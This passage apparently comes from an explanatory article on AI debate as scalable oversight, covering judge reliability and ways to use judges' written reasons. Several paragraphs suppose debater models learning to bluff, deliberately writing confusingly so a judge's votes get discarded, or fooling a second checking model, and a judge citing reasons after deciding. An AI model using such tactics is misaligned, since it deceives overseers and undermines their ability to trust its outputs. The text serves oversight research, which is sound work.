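With an opponent present, the standard judge still worked carefully through both the solution and the critique, but it was hard to correct. The opponent trained on true labels, described earlier, learned to recognize wrong solutions much more readily than to convince the judge of the truth. Elasky and colleagues say the opponent could learn to be a good classifier, and the difficulty was getting the judge to use the opponent's classifications.

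Kenton and colleagues suggest two explanations, an erratic judge and a stubborn one. More votes per debate would help with an erratic judge, but eight votes from a stubborn judge are no better than one. The opponent's task was also harder than usual, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The two rewards measure different things, so their learning curves can't be compared directly. The team also did not study the transcripts in detail.

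### What nobody has tried with written reasons

In training, the judge's reasons have so far mattered only through their effect on the final vote. The Google DeepMind debaters received a number, without the judge's explanation of why they had won or lost. These experiments don't show whether developers could make better use of the reasons.

One possibility is to show them to the debaters before a final turn. The proposer could then correct a misreading, such as the one about letter 9, and the opponent could point out that the program has no special case for 0. But the opponent would also learn which of its charges the judge had accepted without checking. Over thousands of debates, it might learn to bluff sooner than it would from the reward alone.

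A developer could also have a second model check the judge's reasons. It would compare each statement the judge makes about the solution with the solution itself, and discard any vote that rests on a false statement. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it would have caught both of the mistakes just mentioned. But a debater who expects to lose would then have a reason to write confusingly, because a confused judge makes more false statements and more of its votes would be discarded. The debaters could also try to fool the second model.

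The rules could require the judge to cite the step that decided the case. An opponent would then earn nothing for complaining that a solution falls short of a proof unless the judge could name where it does. This requirement would add some structure to free-form debate, whose limits are the subject of *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026), by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues. It would work only for rejections, since no single step shows that a solution is right. It would therefore favour the proposer, especially one whose error is spread over many steps. If the judge rules on the final answer, a faulty step also isn't enough to justify a rejection, because the answer could still be right.

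A judge can also decide first and pick a step to cite afterwards, so the citation may have little to do with the verdict. An experimenter could test for this by correcting the cited step, leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged, and asking the judge again. If the judge still rejects the solution for the same supposed error, the cited step did not determine the verdict.
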